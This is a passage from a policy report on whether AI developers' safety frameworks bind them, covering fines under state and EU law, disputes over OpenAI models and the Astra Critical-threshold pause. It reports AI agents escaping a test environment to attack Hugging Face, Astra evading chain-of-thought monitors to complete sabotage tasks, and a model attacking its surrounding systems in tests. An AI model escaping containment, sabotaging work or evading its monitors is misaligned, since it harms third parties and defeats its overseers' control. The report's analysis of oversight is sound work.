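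The evidence for the November finding is harder to publish, because forecasts for future models could reveal what a company plans to build. Zinner notes that such forecasts were among the evidence that Anthropic didn't let METR describe. They are also the evidence readers would most need to assess a finding based on expectations. METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might not have settled whether the finding was right. But readers could have seen how much the finding depended on which interpretations Anthropic chose.

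Delaying publication could protect the secrets and still let readers check the finding later. Anthropic could give its forecasts to an outside evaluator on the day of the determination and agree that the evaluator will publish them a year later. By then the forecasts would be much less useful to competitors, and readers could compare them with what had happened.

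## Consequences for breaking a framework

A consequence for breaking a framework is a loss that the company or its leaders would have avoided by following it. Losses from an accident don't count if the company would have suffered them even if it had complied.

A company can write a penalty into its own framework, or a law can impose one. A fine that applies to every large developer can make all their frameworks more binding, but only a penalty the company chose helps outsiders tell one developer from another.

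### What the frameworks provide

Under Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, a suspected violation mostly leads to an investigation, a correction and, at Anthropic, a report to the board. Neither framework requires the company to forfeit money or executives to lose a bonus. This works well for small lapses, such as the round of tests Anthropic finished three days late, since harsh penalties would discourage staff from reporting them. But after a serious breach, the leaders who caused it may also decide the consequences.

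A company could bind itself more tightly with a version of Schelling's bet on the house. For example, it could put $500 million in escrow and let an independent panel give the money away if the company released a model without a required safeguard. A company that kept its promises would lose little except the use of the money. No leading developer is known to have done this.

### Fines in California, New York and the EU

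California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to the law's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

The law penalizes a developer for breaking its own framework, failing to publish a required document, failing to report a critical safety incident, or making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

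The law has an exception for false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but not for breaking the framework. If a company honestly misreads its framework, skips a safeguard and announces that it has complied, it may have a defense for the announcement but not for the missing safeguard. A court could still treat the violation as less severe.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law. The amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The state's Attorney General can sue for these penalties, but private citizens can't. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will write detailed rules. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI,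 according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The EU's AI Act penalizes a broken framework indirectly. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a company can show that it complies by following the Code of Practice. If a company fails in those duties because it ignored its framework, the European Commission can fine it under Article 101, provided the failure was intentional or negligent.

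| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General, with rules from the Department of Financial Services | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Does breaking the framework count as a violation? | Yes | Yes | Only if the company also fails in its duties under the Act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
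| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Commission able to fine since August 2, 2026 |

As of early December 2026, no authority had announced a penalty against a developer for breaking its safety framework. Developers' White House commitments have no legal force, so breaking them carries no fine.

SB 53 also gives the state no systematic way to check compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The law does bar developers from retaliating against staff responsible for handling critical safety risks who have reasonable cause to report a violation, including a breach of the framework. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal channel and share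 the reports with officers and directors every quarter, but they don't have to show the chief executive a report in which an employee accuses that executive.

A precise framework makes this protection more useful. If the framework requires two people to open a vault, an employee who sees one person open it alone has good reason to believe the company broke a rule. But an employee who thinks that safeguards don't "sufficiently minimize" risk may worry that a court will see only a difference of opinion.

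### Deception, nuisance and securities law

Older laws can also apply when a company breaks its framework, because a company that promises a safeguard it doesn't use may be deceiving its customers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. Axios reported that it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month. Such demands seek evidence and don't mean the agency has found wrongdoing by either company.

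The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception. It can obtain an order governing the company's future conduct, and fines become possible if the company violates the order. Facebook settled with the FTC over its privacy promises in 2012 without a fine, then agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement. A similar order could turn parts of a voluntary safety framework into duties that the company can't amend on its own.

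California has gone further than an inquiry and sued OpenAI over a cyberattack in July, as Attorney General Rob Bonta announced in the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control while failing "to comply with its own internal policies". No court has ruled on these claims yet.

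The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. SB 53's duty to report a loss of control over a model probably didn't apply to the attack, because it covers only losses of control that cause death or bodily injury. Lawmakers had narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considers the omission a mistake.

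The older laws may also cost a company more. The unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts have some freedom in how they count violations. If a court counted each misled customer separately, 400 customers could bring the penalty to SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The state is also asking for an injunction, which could force OpenAI to change how it tests models. A nuisance claim depends on the harm a company causes, so the company can't avoid it by promising less.

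Securities law matters most to companies that sell shares to the public, as Anthropic now does. Investors can sue over a false statement of material fact in a prospectus, and the company can be liable even if it didn't mean to mislead anyone. Damages depend largely on how far the share price falls, so they can far exceed SB 53's fines.

Vague wording also gives companies some protection from shareholder suits. In 2017, a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had resigned after violating the company's code of ethics. The court considered the code aspirational, so publishing it wasn't a promise that executives were following it. A company whose safety framework merely "aims" to reduce risk could raise the same defense. A statement that outside testers spent 100 hours on a particular model would be much easier to prove false.

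### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation that a company had violated SB 53 by breaking its framework concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required at that level.

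The safeguards at issue are meant to stop a misaligned model, which is one that acts against its developers' wishes, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their work. A table in the framework lists the risks at each threshold in one column and the safeguards in another. For High cybersecurity, one entry in the safeguards column requires High-standard protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment".

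The entry contains no further condition, but the risk column beside it describes a danger that arises "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning the model can carry out a long series of actions without human direction. Such a model might evade OpenAI's monitoring and make every other risk harder to control.

OpenAI read the two columns together to mean that a model needs the misalignment safeguards only if it has both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated that autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the report it published with the model.

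The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked this autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the rule ambiguous.

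The Midas Project has the better reading of the text, because a reader would normally look in the safeguards column to find out what the company must do, and the condition isn't there. Another passage in the framework counts against OpenAI. It calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has High or Critical capabilities "in any of the Tracked Categories", which include cybersecurity. OpenAI could reply that this passage applies only to models capable of long-range autonomy, because it appears in a row about that ability, under the heading "Potential response".

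OpenAI's reading has a sensible purpose, because a model that can't act alone for long is less likely to escape monitoring. But the company explained its reading only when it released a model that would otherwise have needed the safeguards. If it had amended the table a month earlier, it would have had a much stronger defense.

Even on the Midas Project's reading, a breach isn't certain. The safeguards entry concerns large-scale *internal* deployment, so releasing the model to customers wouldn't violate it unless OpenAI's own staff also used the model widely. It is also unclear whether the model was High, because OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" of this and was taking a precautionary approach. However, OpenAI said the label activated "the associated safeguards", which makes it harder to argue that a precautionary label triggers only the safeguards a company chooses to apply.

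The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It had announced no action over the model by early December, so no court has decided which reading is correct.

### The missing risk tiers

In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of three more violations. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, although its *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out tiers for risks such as loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident it complied with the law.

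By then, the *Frontier Governance Framework* had become OpenAI's official framework under SB 53. It commits the company to using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", so a missing tier isn't necessarily a breach. But it also says, without that qualification, that OpenAI currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments, including the results, when it releases a new frontier model. If OpenAI assessed loss of control for Astra under this framework, it had to publish a summary. If it didn't, it has to explain why its framework describes such assessments as current practice.

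### Would the fine deter a breach?

Suppose a company can release a model now or spend a month adding a safeguard that its framework requires. The new model would raise revenue by 5%, and the state would have a 20% chance of winning the maximum fine for one violation. Both percentages are invented.

Under SB 53's revenue threshold, even the smallest company the law fully covers takes in about $42 million a month. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's annualized revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, which is about $1.7 billion a month.

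| | Smallest company covered | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $500 million | $20 billion |
| Extra revenue from releasing a month earlier | $2.1 million | $83 million |
| Expected fine, SB 53 ($1 million maximum) | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |
| Expected fine, earlier bill ($10 million maximum) | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected fine at 3% of annual revenue | $3 million | $120 million |

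OpenAI's gain is more than 400 times the expected fine. Even if running the model used up half of the extra revenue, OpenAI would still gain about $42 million. A guaranteed $1 million fine wouldn't change its decision. The $10 million maximum in the earlier bill would have roughly canceled the gain for the smallest company, but not for OpenAI.

A fine set as a share of revenue grows with the company. In this example, a 3% fine outweighs the extra revenue once the chance of being fined exceeds about 14%, whatever the company's size. The EU sets its maximum fine this way, although the Commission would have to prove a violation of the AI Act.

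The total fine under SB 53 could be higher because the law doesn't define how to count violations. A missing safeguard, a missing report and a misleading statement might count as three violations, for a maximum of $3 million. A court might instead count each day of noncompliance as a violation, which would raise the maximum to $30 million for a month. Even then, a 20% chance of the full fine is an expected cost of only $6 million.

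The calculation leaves out some larger consequences. A lawsuit could expose embarrassing internal documents, and a court's finding that a company broke its safety promises might drive away customers, investors and staff. An injunction that kept the model off the market for a month would remove the whole gain from releasing it early. SB 53 may therefore deter companies mainly by letting a court officially find that they broke their frameworks.

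### Do penalties reward vague frameworks?

If the law punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks, they may write frameworks that are hard to break. A company that promises two-person approval for all access to model weights risks a fine whenever one person gets in alone. A competitor that promises "appropriate" access controls gives outsiders less to check and is much less likely to be fined, even if its security is worse.

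This argument depends partly on companies being free to choose their own rules, as they largely are in California. The law doesn't specify the standards or methods a framework must contain, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes, but it holds companies to whatever they write. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told *Fortune* that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

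The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute suggests that vague wording also reduces the risk of a penalty. OpenAI's rule was more specific than most, but one disputed phrase still gave the company a defense. A rule requiring "appropriate" safeguards would have given the Midas Project even less basis for alleging a violation.

The fines may be too small to affect what companies write. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of breaking a promise, and the state would prove 90% of breaches if the promise is precise but only 10% if it is vague. With a $1 million fine, vague wording saves the company $160,000 in expectation, which is trivial for a large developer. With a $600 million fine, it saves $96 million. Raising the fine would therefore discourage breaches but also encourage vague wording. Lawyers may advise vague wording even when fines are low, because lawsuits are expensive and a first ruling could set a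 precedent.

Precision also has benefits that could outweigh this risk. Business customers may want firm assurances, and companies score higher on ratings such as SaferAI's when their commitments are definite. These benefits are probably modest, since companies already used vague language when no law penalized them for breaking a framework. OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" standard, for example, dates from April 2025, five months before California's governor signed SB 53.

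Companies' actions since then fit the argument but don't prove it. In May 2026, three months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* and designated it as its framework under SB 53. In the section on mitigations, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations", tailored to each model "as appropriate", but doesn't tie a specific safeguard to each tier. OpenAI describes its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go "beyond current legal requirements".

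If OpenAI now skipped a safeguard that only the Preparedness Framework required, it could argue that it hadn't broken its official framework. Moving the detailed promises out of the official framework therefore probably reduced the company's legal exposure, although SB 53 still bars it from making misleading statements in any document about how it manages catastrophic risk. The change may have had another purpose, since the new document also covers the EU's code. xAI's removal of its numerical limits in June 2026 is similarly ambiguous, because the limits made breaches easy to spot but were also poor measures of danger.

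### Minimum content rules

Lawmakers can make vagueness itself a violation by specifying what a framework must contain. For example, a rule could require each framework to give the following for every threshold:

- The test that will decide whether a model has crossed it, and the result that counts as crossing.
- At least one safeguard that the company will then apply, and the minimum performance it must achieve.
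- The officer who makes the determination.

A company that wrote only "appropriate safeguards" would break this rule on the day it published its framework, before any model became dangerous. A regulator could establish the violation by reading the text.

SB 53 sets weak requirements for what a framework must contain. It must cover ten topics, including thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment and internal use, but the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. A company would violate the law by leaving internal use out of its framework, but might comply by promising to assess it "holistically".

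New York's law requires more detail than that. A company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same topics. "In detail" is vague, but the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* authorizes the new office to adopt rules implementing the law, and those rules could specify how much detail is enough. The EU code also calls for more specific content. METR (2025) based a template mainly on the code, with sections on how the company decides which risks are acceptable, when it expects to reach higher risk tiers, and how well its safeguards work.

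These rules could make it much harder for companies to be vague, but a company may still meet every requirement with easy promises, such as a distant threshold or a weak filter. To prevent this, a regulator has to judge whether the commitments are demanding enough, which takes expertise and brings the law closer to setting safety standards. If the regulator sets standards too early, companies may have to keep using outdated tests. Ziosi (2026) describes the same dilemma in *Trust but Verify* and treats the level of detail in frameworks as a choice California still has to make.

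Courts could also discourage vagueness without new rules on what frameworks must contain. In contract law, a court may interpret an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. If courts read safety frameworks the same way, companies would have a reason to write clearly, and OpenAI would have weakened its defense by calling its own wording "ambiguous." SB 53 leaves some room for this because courts must interpret it liberally to serve its purposes.

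California may soon replace some of this freedom with fixed requirements. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps toward "mandatory safety standards and oversight". CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta and a state senator have since introduced a bill to slow AI development and better manage its risks. If California sets safety standards, companies will have to meet them even if their own frameworks are vague.

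## A test of the markers: OpenAI's Astra model

In August and September 2026, OpenAI applied the highest threshold in its safety framework for the first time, to its Astra model. The threshold, "Critical" for cybersecurity, required a halt in development, the framework's strictest response. The case is a good test of the markers because complying went against OpenAI's interest in releasing a new flagship model quickly, and the company published a lot about what it did. But the framework's effect is hard to isolate, because other OpenAI models had caused a serious security incident a few weeks earlier, and the company might have slowed down without any framework.

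### The halt clause

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model can reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in two ways. It can find unknown flaws (zero-days) and build working attacks on them "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. A hardened system, such as an up-to-date web browser, is one whose makers have added extra defenses.

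OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It must also have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

OpenAI can therefore end the halt by writing its own standard. The framework's appendix gives examples of safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones. That was defensible in April 2025, when OpenAI had no Critical model and expected to update the framework before it had one. But Astra reached the threshold while the April 2025 text was still in force, so when the clause first mattered, nobody outside the company could know what OpenAI had to specify before it resumed work.

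### From the incident to the release

| Date in 2026 | Event | Effect on OpenAI's work |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI models under test break into the systems of Hugging Face and other services | OpenAI pauses some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks |
| August 7 | OpenAI announces that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra | It pauses Astra work that does not meet stricter security controls |
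| August 18 | OpenAI describes its new safeguards and their cost | Its largest planned training run and many Astra workloads remain on hold |
| August 28 | New requirements for large runs are in place | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| September 1 | OpenAI determines that Astra meets the Critical threshold | Some smaller experimental runs remain on hold |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases Astra | Advanced cybersecurity features go to a limited group first |

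The August 7 finding was preliminary. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical. OpenAI did so on September 1, four days after the large training run resumed and two days before the release.

### Whether Astra crossed the line

OpenAI's strongest evidence came from its own security experts. They gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, but no ideas about where to look. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's defenses, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also broke through an operating system's defenses within 12 hours.

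Irregular, an outside security lab, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown vulnerabilities in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

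Two informed outsiders could read all this and disagree about whether Astra counts as Critical. One could say that a browser and an operating system are the kind of targets OpenAI had in mind. The other could reply that two systems aren't "many" and that Irregular's fully hardened targets withstood attack. OpenAI hasn't defined "many" or "hardened". It also hasn't said what score on its hacking tests would count as Critical, although it did give warning scores for its biology tests. Astra scored 100% on one public hacking test, but that result is of little use because OpenAI thinks the model may have seen some of the flaws during training.

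So the threshold was not very specific, and a company that wanted to avoid the label could have argued that Astra was only High. OpenAI took the stricter view, which counts in its favor, particularly on August 7, when the finding brought new restrictions. The September 1 determination required less sacrifice because the safeguards were ready by then. A Critical label also shows customers how capable a model is, which may appeal to those who want it for defensive security work.

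### The missing Critical standard

OpenAI came closest to setting a Critical standard on September 1, in the same post as the determination. It wrote that its safeguards "must robustly prevent" malicious users from developing attacks on hardened critical systems with Astra, and must "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions that the model takes on its own. These are sensible goals, but OpenAI didn't say what result would meet either one. In tests with jailbreaks, for example, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can't tell whether 80% would also have been good enough, or whether 91.5% should have failed.

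Some of the new safeguards are much more precise. In its August 18 post, OpenAI described a monitoring system meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. An employee could easily notice a breach of that rule. But OpenAI presented the rule as part of its "current implementation", so the company can change it without amending the framework.

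OpenAI had apparently published neither a Critical standard nor a new version of the framework by early December. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, describes the company's approach to safeguards at each stage from research to public release, but it does not replace the framework.

OpenAI does badly on this marker because it specified a drastic response in advance but not the condition for ending it. If the 2025 text had included the 30-minute rule and a minimum refusal rate, outsiders could have compared them with what OpenAI reported in August and September.

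### Who decided and who checked

The system card partly shows who decided. OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient for the launch. OpenAI did not publish the recommendation, so outsiders can't tell whether leadership followed it. It also didn't say who approved the August 28 restart, a decision more relevant to the halt clause than the launch was.

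There was also turnover among the people who might have objected. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) listed several recent departures, including that of Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Under the framework, the leader of the safety organization helps the advisory group oversee compliance. During the same period, Constantin reported, OpenAI was disputing a claim that it had disbanded its preparedness team.

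Outside verification covered the model well but the pause poorly. Irregular tested Astra's hacking ability. Four private firms tried to jailbreak the model with its safeguards on, and none found a jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. But the halt clause concerns what happens inside the company during development. No outside body is known to have checked which workloads OpenAI paused, whether they stayed paused, or whether the new monitoring covered everything it should have. An auditor could have checked all of this from internal records without settling any hard question about AI risk. OpenAI's agreements with METR and other embedded assessors came only in November.

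### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI does best on the publication marker. It reached its preliminary finding on the night of August 6 and announced it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also told the White House about the delay. In its final determination, published before the public could use Astra, OpenAI named the model and the threshold and gave its reasons.

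OpenAI also published some unwelcome results. The company acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Astra had more control over that reasoning and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded at sabotage tasks.

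This counts against the claim that the safeguards are sufficient, because monitoring is one of the main protections during development. OpenAI responds that Astra is less likely to misbehave in the first place. In one test, the company gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left them an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of cases and Astra in none. That is a large improvement, but six days after the release OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

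Outsiders can see this conflict in the evidence but not how OpenAI resolved it. The company wrote an internal Safeguards Report and published only a summary, leaving out details that might help attackers. It could have included its estimate of the remaining risk without helping them.

### Whether a breach would have had consequences

OpenAI would probably have faced no fine under SB 53 for ignoring the halt clause, because the framework it designated under that law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has no such clause. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes its top tier for cyberattacks in almost the same words as the Critical threshold, but it allows OpenAI to approve continued development if OpenAI judges that the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels".

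OpenAI could still have faced legal trouble if it had announced a pause and secretly carried on, because SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That gives OpenAI a reason to describe its pause accurately, but not to pause. The Preparedness Framework provides only for "appropriate and proportional corrective action" after a confirmed violation, and OpenAI chooses the action.

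Staff may have been a stronger constraint than the law. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused. If he is right, breaking the framework would have hurt the company even though no regulator could punish it. But researchers worried about the July incident might have left whether or not a framework existed.

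### Did the framework cause the pause?

Published accounts give different reasons for the slowdown in Astra's development. On August 7, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the framework required it. Eleven days later, Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) tied the pause to the Hugging Face incident, but also quoted OpenAI as saying that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Chief executive Sam Altman gave a further reason, saying that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

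Part of the confusion comes from treating several restrictions as one pause. The two-week pause in training looks like a response to the incident, since OpenAI wrote on September 1 that it had paused afterward to harden its training systems. Before OpenAI announced its finding about Astra, staff had also told a security conference that they were "consciously slowing down research to enhance security."

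The framework more plausibly explains the restrictions that applied specifically to Astra. After the incident, OpenAI required monitoring for certain training runs and evaluations of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On August 7, because of the possible Critical capability, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. It also cited that finding as its reason for applying the strictest security controls to Astra. Astra had played no part in the incident, so the incident alone doesn't explain why OpenAI treated it more strictly than other models. However, OpenAI might have taken extra care with the model most capable of hacking even without a written threshold.

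The hold on the largest training run falls in between. OpenAI wanted a more secure environment and more evidence of alignment before going ahead, and it has not said whether the August 7 finding lengthened the hold.

An outsider should learn much less from the slowdown if it followed an embarrassing incident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 30% chance beforehand that OpenAI's framework was binding. Without an incident, a company with a binding framework might slow down 80% of the time, and one with a reputational framework 10% of the time. A slowdown would then raise the chance that OpenAI's framework is binding to 77%. After an embarrassing incident, both kinds of company might slow down more often, say 90% and 60% of the time. The same slowdown would then raise the chance to only 39%.

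OpenAI's behavior in February supports the same conclusion. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the rule about safeguards at the High threshold was ambiguous, and Nolan reported that OpenAI defended releasing the model without the disputed safeguards. In August it faced an ambiguous threshold and chose the more restrictive reading, though the framework's text hadn't changed. Astra was more dangerous, which may fully explain the difference, but the incident had also made a permissive reading much harder to defend in public.

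### A halt or a slowdown

OpenAI kept developing Astra while the largest training run was on hold. Some training and evaluations continued because they already met the new controls, and smaller-scale training continued too. OpenAI also kept working on customer products. Axios wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping".

OpenAI has a reasonable defense under the text. It had already put new safeguards in place when it determined on September 1 that Astra was Critical. If writing those safeguards down counts as specifying a Critical standard, the clause never required OpenAI to halt, and its slowdown in August went beyond what the framework required.

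But on that reading, the halt clause requires very little, because a company could always avoid a halt by leaving its finding at "cannot rule out" until the safeguards were ready. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. If it had done the same here, the clause would have applied from August 7. OpenAI listed stricter controls that day. But a strict reader could call it a breach that some Astra training continued later in the month, while OpenAI was still setting higher requirements for its large runs.

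The text doesn't settle the matter, because OpenAI has not defined "further development", which could mean all work on the model or only work that makes it more capable. OpenAI has also never announced when it considered the Critical standard specified. Stopping every experiment might have been a mistake, since OpenAI needed some of them to test its safeguards, and it moved safety research to the new environments first. A better clause would have exempted that work and stopped the rest.

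### The case that the framework constrained OpenAI

OpenAI wrote that the slowdown came with "great cost and delays to frontier research." It estimated that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference (running a model) that it covers. A spokesperson said that OpenAI would not pass the cost of the monitoring directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI also extended similar monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools, and warned them that the monitoring would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

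Experts told Forlini that OpenAI probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing to investigate the Hugging Face hack, but that part of the spending isn't evidence about the framework, because OpenAI would have had to investigate in any case. The preliminary finding may have delayed Astra's launch by four weeks or by a few days. Astra came out 27 days after the finding, but OpenAI had not announced an earlier release date, so the length of the delay is unknown.

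OpenAI's decision to pause is more impressive because its main rival, Anthropic, didn't slow down with it. In February, Anthropic had dropped its own commitment to pause, and on August 14 it said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and argued that pacing means companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to.

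Toner's distinction matters here because the evidence that OpenAI gave itself some time is good, but the evidence that its framework made it do so is much weaker. The framework probably did affect what OpenAI tested for, how quickly it told the public, and how strictly it guarded this one model. A purely reputational document would be unlikely to produce all of those effects. But OpenAI's conduct doesn't show whether it felt bound by the halt clause, because a company that would have ignored the clause if the safeguards had taken six months longer to build could have acted the same way.

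That longer delay would have been the harder test of the clause, but OpenAI may change or remove the clause before such a delay is needed. On August 18, less than two weeks after it first invoked the Critical threshold, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company's reason was that models were now approaching or reaching thresholds it had largely imagined in 2023. It will be worth checking whether a "cannot rule out" finding is enough to start a halt under the new version, because in August that question determined whether OpenAI had to stop at all.

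## Whether precise commitments show seriousness or invite revision

Soon after the highest threshold in its framework first applied, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework. A rewrite then may mean that the company has learned something, or that the old text has become inconvenient. This uncertainty arises most often with precise commitments, because a company is more likely to want to change duties it has described exactly.

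### The two arguments

The argument that precision shows seriousness extends the earlier point about tied hands. Outsiders can catch a company that breaks a precise commitment, so a company that expects to break its commitment has more to lose by making a precise one than a vague one. On this view, most companies that make precise commitments probably intend to keep them.

A precise commitment doesn't necessarily show seriousness if a company can amend it just before it would have to break it. In the earlier example of a precise promise to pause, a company gained 20 units of goodwill by promising, and the insincere company expected to lose 54 units in penalties. Suppose the insincere company can instead amend the promise and lose 15 units of reputation. It has a 60% chance of wanting to escape the promise, so it now expects to lose only 9 units, and it makes the promise too. The promise separates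 sincere from insincere companies only if a company would lose more than about 33 units by amending it.

The argument that precision invites revision has four steps:

1. Knowledge about AI risk changes quickly, so many precise terms will prove too strict, too lax or impossible to carry out.
2. Companies tend to discover this when a term is about to cost them something, because that is when staff study it closely.
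3. They then rewrite the term under commercial pressure, and outsiders can't tell whether they have learned something or lost their nerve.
4. After several rewrites, staff and outsiders treat every commitment as temporary, including the good ones.

The third step is the weakest, because the timing and content of a change often reveal a lot about the motive. The argument also leaves out that companies revise vague commitments too. If a policy forbids "substantially" increasing risk, staff can count a 10-point rise in novices' success rate as substantial one year and require a 30-point rise the next, and no changelog will record the difference. A company with precise terms may therefore look less reliable than a competitor with vague ones, even if the competitor's practice has shifted just as much.

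### When to fix the terms in advance

Lawmakers face a similar choice. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) explains that lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while courts decide what a standard requires afterwards. A rule takes more work to write because someone has to find the right answer in advance, but a standard takes more work to use because each driver and each court has to find the answer again. Rules therefore suit situations that recur in much the same form, and standards suit rare or unfamiliar ones.

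By this reasoning, a developer should be precise about the recurring parts of its safety work, such as who may access model weights, which tests precede a release and when reports are due. It has a better excuse for leaving open how it will contain the first model that can automate AI research, since nobody has had to contain one yet.

*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes when a rule's content is decided from how detailed the rule is. A developer that commits to "no release until the outside testers have reported" has set a very simple rule in advance. A developer that doesn't know enough to write a detailed rule may still know enough to write a simple one.

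Standards work less well in safety frameworks than in law, though. A court decides whether a driver's speed was unreasonable, but a developer that promised "adequate" safeguards usually decides for itself whether they were adequate. A standard can constrain the developer only if someone else, such as an outside reviewer or a regulator, decides what it requires.

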